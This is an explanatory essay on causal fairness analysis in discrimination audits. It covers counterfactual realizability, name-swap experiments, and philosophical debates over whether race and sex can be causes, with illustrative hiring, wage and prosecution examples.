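Names can also have effects that do not favour either group. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the name, but the evaluative language did, mostly at its extremes. When another model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, its decisions were unstable in both directions and did not consistently favour one group. A standard audit of average rates could miss this instability.

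### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Name swaps are possible because a name can change what an employer perceives without changing the applicant's career. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) generalise this idea in *Counterfactual Realizability*. In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter changes an attribute for everything it influences. In what they call counterfactual randomisation, the experimenter changes the value that one process receives, while the others still receive the natural value.

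Their first example is a system that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises red cars, but a car's colour might also affect how fast people drive it. The auditors therefore edit the footage so that a blue car looks red. The edited footage shows a red car travelling at the speed the driver drove the blue one, so the auditors can observe the nested counterfactual Y(a1, M(a0)) directly from the system's decision.

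A researcher could do the same in hiring by sending real men's applications to employers under women's names. In the earlier example of forceful application letters, this would give the correct direct effect of −16 points. The experiment does not require assuming cross-world independence, since each application keeps any connection between the man's experience and the tone of his letter.

The researcher could test cross-world independence by putting a woman's name on every man's application and listing experience, whether or not he has any. If the assumption held, the employer would hire men who actually have experience at the same rate as men who do not. In the example, the employer would hire 43% of the men with experience and 60% of those without, because the experienced men write forcefully more often.

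Raghavan and Bareinboim prove a general criterion for which combinations of counterfactuals an experiment can sample. List each counterfactual in the question, together with every upstream variable that determines it, as that variable would be under the same settings. An experimenter who can control each arrow in the causal graph separately can sample the combination if and only if no variable appears on the list under two different settings. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), which uses the same criterion, first removes settings that cannot affect the variable in question. In the hiring example, the criterion gives these answers:

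- **Y(a1, m) and M(a0)** can be sampled together, because each variable appears once. This is the pair that cross-world independence is about.
- **Y(a1) and M(a0)** cannot. The decision Y(a1) depends on M(a1), so experience appears under two settings.
- **Y(a1) and Y(a0)** cannot, because the decision itself appears twice.

The criterion assumes that a person can go through each process only once. In the last case, therefore, no experiment can show how the same employer would have judged the rejected woman both as a woman and as a man. This restriction matters less for software, because an auditor can run a deterministic model twice on the same file.

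In the paper's fairness example, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. The college wants to know whether applicants who pass the admissions screen as Black candidates, but are refused a scholarship, would also be refused one if they were presented to the scholarship model as white. The usual test puts one name on each CV and sends it to both models, so it never presents the same applicant as Black to the admissions model and white to the scholarship model.

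For example, suppose that half of the CVs emphasise sport and half emphasise music. Under Black names, the admissions model accepts only the sporty applicants and the scholarship model accepts only the musical ones. Under white names, both models do the reverse. The usual test finds no difference, because under either set of names half of the applicants gain admission and none of them gets a scholarship. But if the college sends each CV to the admissions model with a Black name and to the scholarship model with a white name, everyone who gains admission also gets a scholarship, which shows that the applicants admitted under Black names were refused scholarships because of how the scholarship model responds to those names.

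Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated the training of 1,000 pairs of such models. When they penalised unfairness on the usual test, nearly half of the pairs still had a gap of more than 5 points on the counterfactual measure. When they penalised the counterfactual measure itself, nearly all met the requirement.

Separate control is not always possible. If a clerk read each CV and passed one summary to both models, the summary would have to reflect a Black name for one model and a white name for the other, and the criterion would rule out the experiment. The experiment also assumes that the name is the only sign of race in the file. Raghavan and Bareinboim consider this assumption more defensible for highly standardised applications. In a real application, schools, clubs and letters of reference can also reveal an applicant's race or sex, and changing the name does not remove those signs.

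Even a perfect experiment of this kind answers only part of the objection to cross-world counterfactuals. Because the men's experience is on record, the experiment can measure how employers would treat men's existing applications if they came from women. But it cannot reveal what experience women would have had as men, so a direct effect that combines that experience with the women's other characteristics still depends on a causal model.

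## Whether race and sex can be treated as separable causes

Some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars question whether it is meaningful to speak of changing only a person's race or sex. This doubt is more basic than the disagreements about evidence that make up much of the dispute over direct effects. They give three reasons: no experiment could make such a change, race and sex partly consist of the things an auditor holds fixed, and the answer depends on how much detail the auditor puts in the causal graph. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

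### Causes and manipulation

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. According to Greiner's *Causation and Manipulation*, Holland and Donald Rubin made up the motto "no causation without manipulation". The argument has been applied to race and sex.

1. A causal effect compares what would happen to the same unit, such as a person, under two treatments.
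2. The unit must therefore be able to receive either treatment.
3. Race and sex are attributes. Changing one would turn the person into somebody else, so there is no second treatment that she could have received.
4. Race and sex therefore have no causal effects, and a difference between groups is only an association.

In Holland's example, a student may do well in an exam because her teacher coached her. Coaching can be a cause because the teacher might not have coached her. Saying that she did well because she is a woman means only that women did better than men on average. On this view, the −12 points in the hiring example are not an effect of anything. Holland did not reject causal claims merely because the experiment would be too expensive or unethical to run.

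Rubin later helped to find a way around the argument. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study other people's perceptions of a person's traits rather than the traits themselves. In hiring, the unit is the employer's decision, and the treatment is what the employer believes about the applicant's sex. An employer can read the same application under a man's name or a woman's, so Holland's condition is met.

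In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The work history on an application is settled by then, so an auditor can adjust for it. An interviewer's impression of the applicant forms afterwards and may be an effect of the perception. Gaebler and colleagues used the same reasoning to study prosecutors who read police reports.

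Studying the effect of perceived sex, rather than sex itself, narrows the question. Perceived sex can explain why an employer rejected an application, but not why the applicant had so little experience. It therefore can't be used to define counterfactual fairness, which depends on how the applicant's whole career might have differed if their sex had been different.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, instead divide race into elements. A researcher can't assign a person's race but can show an employer a racial cue, such as a name. The original paper on counterfactual fairness similarly treats an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller interventions. Both replies make the changes easier to imagine, but someone must still decide which small changes add up to a change of race. The effects of the parts also need not sum to the effect of the whole. In the hiring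 example, the direct and indirect effects summed to −20 points, while the total effect was −16.

Other researchers think that obstacles to manipulating a variable in an experiment have no bearing on whether it is a cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, include Clark and Madelyn Glymour in this group. These researchers think it is enough to imagine setting the variable to another value, which is how structural causal models define an intervention.

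A comparison with smoking supports this position. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but can still learn what smoking does by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers. Holland could accept this, because an experiment that made people smoke is possible in principle. The comparison is a stronger objection to his third premise, because we can say that smoking made someone ill even though they might have been a very different person had they never smoked.

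In an audit of decisions, studying the decision-maker's perception of race or sex is enough to answer the objection that these attributes cannot be manipulated. The objection still has some force against claims about how race or sex affects a person's whole life, because it is unclear what would have had to change and when.

### Holding social practices fixed

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the debate about manipulation was framed wrongly. Résumé studies can work around the practical limits on manipulation, as the comedian Eddie Murphy did when he passed as white in a television sketch, but she disputes what such manipulations change.

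1. The counterfactual model requires a clearly defined treatment and units that are otherwise identical.
2. To meet this requirement, researchers have to reduce race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name.
3. Race is not its signs. It consists of the social practices and meanings that give the signs their importance.
4. Switching the signs while holding the practices fixed is therefore not a change of race, and the result is not the effect of race.

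Phenomenal World supports the third premise by asking why researchers compare employers' responses to Greg and Jamal, but not to Katie and Claire. A gap between Katies and Claires would be a stranger form of irrationality, and in that sense more interesting. But few people would call it discrimination, even if the direct effect were the same size in both studies, because the names Katie and Claire do not mark groups with different histories and positions in society.

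Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. On this view, we need an account of the practices that make up the category and a moral theory of fair treatment to recognise discrimination, and a non-zero effect cannot replace either.

She is right that a name is not a race, but a résumé study does not depend on the two being the same. If an employer calls Greg and ignores Jamal because of what the name Jamal means to people, the study detects a response to the meanings she has in mind. Her argument is a stronger objection to a claim about how Jamal's life would have gone if he had been white and his surroundings had stayed the same.

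### Red, crimson and the requirement of modularity

In a 2020 paper on machine learning, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the objection to cover sex and directed it at causal graphs. Mossé and colleagues reconstruct the argument in four steps.

1. A person suffers direct discrimination only if the protected attribute caused the worse treatment.
2. An attribute can be a cause in a causal model only if one can intervene on it separately from the model's other variables. This requirement is called modularity.
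3. Society constructs race and sex partly out of those other variables, so no one can intervene on them separately.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial or sex discrimination.

An arrow from "red" to "crimson" in a causal graph would be a mistake, because crimson is a way of being red, not an effect of it. Nobody can turn a red ball blue and keep it crimson. If being Black in the United States partly consists of having a certain position in housing, schooling and work, an arrow from race to neighbourhood may be the same kind of mistake.

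Mossé and colleagues imagine an audit for sex discrimination in which a male and a female actor attend job interviews. To hold everything but sex the same, the actors have similar résumés, give similar answers, and both wear skirts and make-up. But matching their clothes creates a new difference, because the woman follows the usual conventions of dress and the man breaks them. Dressing the man in a suit avoids that difference, but then the actors' clothes no longer match.

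How serious this objection is depends on the mediator. Work experience does not change whether someone is a woman, so treating it as a separate variable, as in the hiring example, seems harmless. Dress is a harder case, and so is pregnancy, as the *Dekker* judgment showed. The objection therefore does not rule out direct effects in general, but it gives auditors a reason to check whether each variable they hold fixed is a consequence of the attribute or part of it.

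### What a decision-maker perceives

The shift from race to perceived race was meant to avoid these difficulties. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that it does not, because perceiving someone's race involves more than registering a label.

They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. In one version the woman has warts and a pointed hat, and in the other she has neither. The anthropologist might say she is holding the action fixed and varying only whether the woman seems to be a witch. But her subjects see a witch casting a spell in the first version and a lady talking to herself in the second.

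Race can similarly affect how people perceive behaviour. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite an experiment in which Kunda and Thagard found that people are more likely to regard a push as violent when the person pushing is Black. Signs of status can also affect how people perceive race. Freeman and colleagues found that people were more likely to categorise someone as Black when that person wore low-status clothing.

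Now take a prosecutor who reads that an arrested person has no previous arrests. The usual effect of perceived race is

E[Y(a1, m) − Y(a0, m)]

where m is the record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that m does not mean the same thing on both sides. Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, so a prosecutor who knows this may find a clean record more surprising in a Black person than in a white one. If R(a, m) is what the prosecutor makes of the record m for someone of perceived race a, the comparison is really

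E[Y(a1, R(a1, m)) − Y(a0, R(a0, m))]

They represent race and record with a single symbol. They do not want to call this an interaction, because that would suggest two separate meanings that later combine. They point out that people do not read the word "effect" by reading "e" and then letting it interact with "ffect".

Both expressions compare the same two files, so they give the same number, but the inference drawn from it differs. Suppose a prosecutor charges 50% of white people with clean records. For Black people with clean records, the prosecutor's hostility adds 5 percentage points to the rate, and the greater weight given to a clean record subtracts 5, so the measured effect is zero. Someone who thinks the extra weight is a fair response to unequal policing will say that the prosecutor discriminates despite the zero effect, while someone who thinks prosecutors should read every record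 identically will see two forms of unequal treatment that cancel out.

In their charging study, Gaebler and colleagues estimated a near-zero effect of race on prosecutors' charging decisions, setting aside discrimination by the police. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this earlier discrimination also shapes what race means to the prosecutor, so no statistical adjustment can remove it.

They add that researchers often try to measure both the whole effect of perceiving race and disparate treatment, and that these aims can conflict. Studies have found that distinctively Black names prompt beliefs about income and criminal records. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who supplies identical information about income removes part of the effect. This may be justified because people with the same income deserve the same treatment, but that is a moral reason, and researchers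 seldom state it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to say what they think perceiving race involves and which responses to it are unfair. They do not conclude that tests of discrimination are impossible or misguided. Their demand is reasonable, and an auditor could meet it in little more than a paragraph. Doing so would matter most when the audit's result is close to zero.

### The same facts and three direct effects

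The size of a direct effect, as the example of employment gaps showed, depends on which mediators the auditor includes. Lily Hu argues in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) that this is more than a technicality. Her example is the effect of race on wages in a labour market where Black and white workers tend to hold different kinds of job. With numbers put in for illustration, it looks like this:

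| | White workers | Black workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the better-paid segment | 70% | 40% |
| Hourly pay in the better-paid segment | $30 | $29 |
| Hourly pay in the other segment | $20 | $19 |
| Average hourly pay | $27 | $23 |

In an example without confounding, one analyst draws a single arrow from race to wages and treats the segmented labor market as background, just as someone who says a match caused a fire does not mention oxygen. In this graph, the direct effect of being Black is −$4 an hour. A second analyst adds a node for the worker's segment of the market. Being Black lowers the chance of a better-paid job by 30 percentage points, and such a job pays $10 an hour more, so −$3 of the effect is now indirect and the direct effect is −$1.

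A third analyst knows that the last dollar arises because managers put Black workers in lower pay grades, and that everyone in the same segment and grade earns the same. When this analyst adds a node for pay grade, the direct effect is zero. All three analysts agree on every fact about this labour market, including the total effect of −$4, but if discrimination is defined as the direct effect, they disagree about whether there is any.

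Hu expects statisticians to find it banal that adding variables can shrink a coefficient. She asks what the shrinking quantity is supposed to measure. Discrimination can be defined negatively, as whatever remains after the analyst has accounted for all the indirect effects, in which case the amount depends on the causal graph. It can also be defined positively, as the effect of a particular mechanism, usually racial animus. That definition does not depend on the graph, but no calculation shows that the remaining gap is due to animus, so the analyst has to assume that nothing else could explain it.

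Hu argues that the problem also applies to résumé studies, because they do not make two applicants identical in everything but their names. Researchers match the applicants' work histories but ignore their favourite colours and pets, because they believe that people with the same work history deserve the same response and that a difference in favourite colour would not justify a different one. Hu shares that belief and accepts that these studies find discrimination, but she denies that the belief comes from the statistics.

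The problem is smaller for a single decision than for wages across an economy. An employer who screens written applications has a definite set of information, which the auditor can hold fixed. The problem returns when the decision-maker has produced some of that information. Hu mentions a police officer's perception that someone is acting suspiciously. Giving that perception its own node in the causal graph implies that it is distinct from the perception of race. The pay grades in the example raise the same doubt, since the managers who award them may be the people under investigation.

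Hu also questions statements such as "half of the disparity would remain if Black and white people had the same incomes". To calculate such a figure, an analyst equalises incomes and assumes the other equations stay the same. But in a society where incomes had always been equal, the police might see Black people differently, and being Black might mean something else. The earlier calculation that the hiring gap would fall to 12 points if women acquired men's experience depends on the same kind of assumption. That assumption is safer for one employer over a year or two than for a whole society.

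### Which white Greg?

Letting other attributes change along with race does not remove the need to choose. The blogger Jessica, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, quotes an example in which Hu asks who the white counterpart of a job applicant named Jamal would be. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School, which Hu describes as predominantly Black. She offers three candidates:

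| Candidate | School | Grade average | What changes besides race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Pomona | 3.7 | Nothing |
| Greg 1 | Pomona | 3.9 | Grades, by the racial gap at Pomona |
| Greg 2 | Diamond Ranch, described as predominantly white | 3.82 | School, and grades by the national racial gap |

A reader of the blog pointed out that the real schools are both mostly Hispanic, but the example does not depend on that.

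Suppose the employer calls back everyone with an average of at least 3.85. Only Greg 1 gets a callback. With a cutoff of 3.8, Greg 2 gets one too. Comparing Jamal with Greg corresponds to a direct effect, while comparing him with Greg 1 or Greg 2 lets some consequences of race change, as path-specific effects do.

Deciding which paths are unfair would not fully settle the matter. Two analysts who agree that Jamal's grades reflect unfair obstacles might still disagree about whether to measure those obstacles within his school or across the country. A complete set of structural equations would resolve this, but someone has to choose the population from which to estimate them. Jessica concludes that machine-learning researchers who use causal methods still face a hard problem in social science, and that experts would have to agree on both which paths are unfair and which population to use.

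### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may partly consist of names, schooling and social position, but argue that it can still be a cause. They reject the assumption, shared by both sides of the modularity dispute, that every relevant variable belongs in one model at one level of detail.

Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. One model uses fine shades and the other uses broad colours. A mapping, which they call an alignment, sends crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The two models fit together if it makes no difference whether we

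- change the shade in the detailed model and then translate the result into the simpler one, or
- translate the change into the simpler model first and make it there.

This condition, called causal consistency, holds for the bird because changing crimson to cyan stops the pecking, just as changing red to blue does. Colour and shade never appear in the same model, so nobody has to change one while holding the other fixed.

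For race, the detailed model contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and so on, and the alignment states which combinations of these amount to being Black or white. A résumé study then measures an effect of race if

P(callback | do(A = a1)) − P(callback | do(A = a0)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 0))

where the two résumés differ only in the name.

This answers the modularity argument. It also helps with manipulability, because one could in principle change the detailed features. But it does not justify every graph in which A appears alongside its mediators, because if an alignment makes neighbourhood part of race, neighbourhood cannot also be a mediator at the same level.

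It is doubtful that different changes to a résumé can be treated as the same change in race, because employers respond to the details, unlike a bird that pecks at anything red regardless of shade. Suppose that changing Greg to Jamal lowers the callback rate by 2 points, and changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 6. If both count as changing the applicant's race, the effect of race is either −2 or −6 points, and the average of −4 matches neither. Mossé and colleagues consider it an open and largely empirical question whether any plausible alignment between race and such details is even approximately consistent across different settings.

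They also require the comparison to be morally relevant. The Jamals whose résumés match Greg's may be few and unusual. An auditor can still compare them with the Gregs if people with those qualifications ought to be treated the same, but the auditor has to defend that claim. By the same reasoning, the auditor in the interview example can dress both actors in skirts, perhaps to learn how employers treat men who break conventions, without pretending that dress has nothing to do with gender.

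In *Bostock*, the alignment could divide men and women into those who conform to expectations for their sex and those who do not. Being attracted to men would then help place a man in the second group, and comparing him with a heterosexual man would test for sex discrimination. The dissenting justices in effect used an alignment that excludes sexual orientation from sex. The framework makes this disagreement clear but does not resolve it. The same is true of Hu's wage example, where analysts still have to decide what counts as part of race.

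Some critics say that discrimination should be explained by social norms, not causes. Mossé and colleagues reply that an explanation based on social norms can also be causal. One question is whether an employer would have hired a woman if she had been a man, given what being a woman means now. Another is whether the employer would have hired her if being a woman had meant something different, for example if nobody expected women to do most of the childcare. Only the first resembles the questions that audits are used to answer.

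### Race as the decision-maker sees it

The economist Evan Rose builds the social construction of race into a statistical model. In Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, perceived race is a number r between 0 and 1, from "most white" to "most Black". It depends on everything the decision-maker can observe, which may include dress and criminal record as well as skin colour. The decision depends on r and also on those characteristics directly. Discrimination means that the decision would change if r changed and the characteristics did not:

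Y(r, m) ≠ Y(r′, m)

Racial identity (r) depends on the other characteristics (m), so holding more of them fixed may leave less of a racial contrast to study. Rose suggests that an employer may see less difference in social identity between Emily and Latisha if both have top honours in mathematics from Harvard.

Rose looked for this in a US survey of 1,905 Black and white workers. Interviewers had rated the workers' skin shade on a scale from 1 to 10, and listeners had judged from recordings whether each speaker was Black. The table shows the differences between Black and white workers as he added controls.

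| Controls | Log wages | Share of listeners who judged the speaker to be Black | Skin shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.248 | +28 points | +4.29 |
| Sex, birth year and region | −0.202 | +16 points | +4.21 |
| Education added | −0.115 | +14 points | +4.17 |
| Aptitude scores added | −0.047 | +11 points | +4.10 |

The controls removed 81% of the wage gap, but this may overstate how much of the gap reflects employers rewarding skills, because the controls also removed 61% of the difference in speech. If employers perceived race only through speech, the wage gap per unit of perceived difference would have fallen by only 51%. If they perceived it only through skin shade, the fall would have stayed close to 81%. Neither assumption is realistic, and the correct figure depends on how employers perceived these workers, which the survey did not measure.

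Rose proposes two ways to test for discrimination. One is to find a cue that changes perceived race but does not affect the decision in any other way. Researchers hope names are such a cue. The other is to decide what ought to matter and hold only that fixed. Goncalves and Mello, for instance, compared the penalties that Florida Highway Patrol officers gave to motorists caught at the same speed. Their comparison assumes that the car and the driver's manner are irrelevant or unrelated to perceived race, and Rose accepts that such assumptions are normative.

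His model avoids Holland's objection, since cues can vary even if a person's race cannot. It also allows other facts about a person to shape how people see their race, and perceived race to alter how much a given fact counts. It does not provide a neutral way to separate racial from non-racial characteristics. It implies that researchers should measure perceived race directly, because a gap that disappears after many controls may have disappeared for the wrong reason.

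### Leaving the attribute alone

Joshua Loftus, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, has since helped develop an alternative that never changes anyone's race or sex. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) ask what, other than race or sex, would have to be different for people to get a different decision. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which change the background factors U instead of the equations, as the backtracking direct effects described earlier do.

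In their hiring example, an employer accepts everyone in the majority group but accepts minority applicants only if their qualifications exceed a threshold. A rejected minority applicant can therefore get the job only by becoming better qualified. Suppose that qualifications have a standard normal distribution in both groups and that the threshold is the mean. Among the situations in which an applicant gets the job, the average qualification equals the mean for the majority and is about 0.8 standard deviations above it for the minority.

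Bynum and colleagues turn this into a criterion. The analyst first chooses an opportunity set S, which contains the changeable things that represent a person's opportunities. A predictor gives groups equal opportunity if, for every outcome y,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y, A = a0) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, A = a1)

The asterisks mark values in the alternative circumstances. The employer in the example violates the criterion, and showing this does not require imagining a minority applicant as a member of the majority.

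This method answers Holland's objection because it does not manipulate an attribute. It also does not require modularity, because it never overrides one equation while leaving the others unchanged. The analyst can treat race simply as a grouping people have created.

But the criterion does not measure a direct effect. Bynum and colleagues simulated an employer choosing between age groups, one of which had better qualifications because of its circumstances. No predictor satisfied the criterion, not even one that made decisions at random. Random decisions treat all applicants alike, so they cannot be disparate treatment, but they fail the criterion because the groups' qualifications differ regardless of the decisions. On the law-school data, four predictors, including a random one and one designed to be counterfactually fair, all failed when the opportunity set included entrance exam scores.

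Bynum and colleagues take such failures as a sign that fairness would require changing the process that produced the imbalance. In the hiring simulation, a suitable predictor can satisfy the criterion if the analyst judges the imbalance acceptable and leaves the unequal qualification out of the opportunity set. Whether the criterion can be satisfied therefore depends on a moral judgement about what counts as opportunity, much as the direct effect in Hu's wage example depends on what counts as race.
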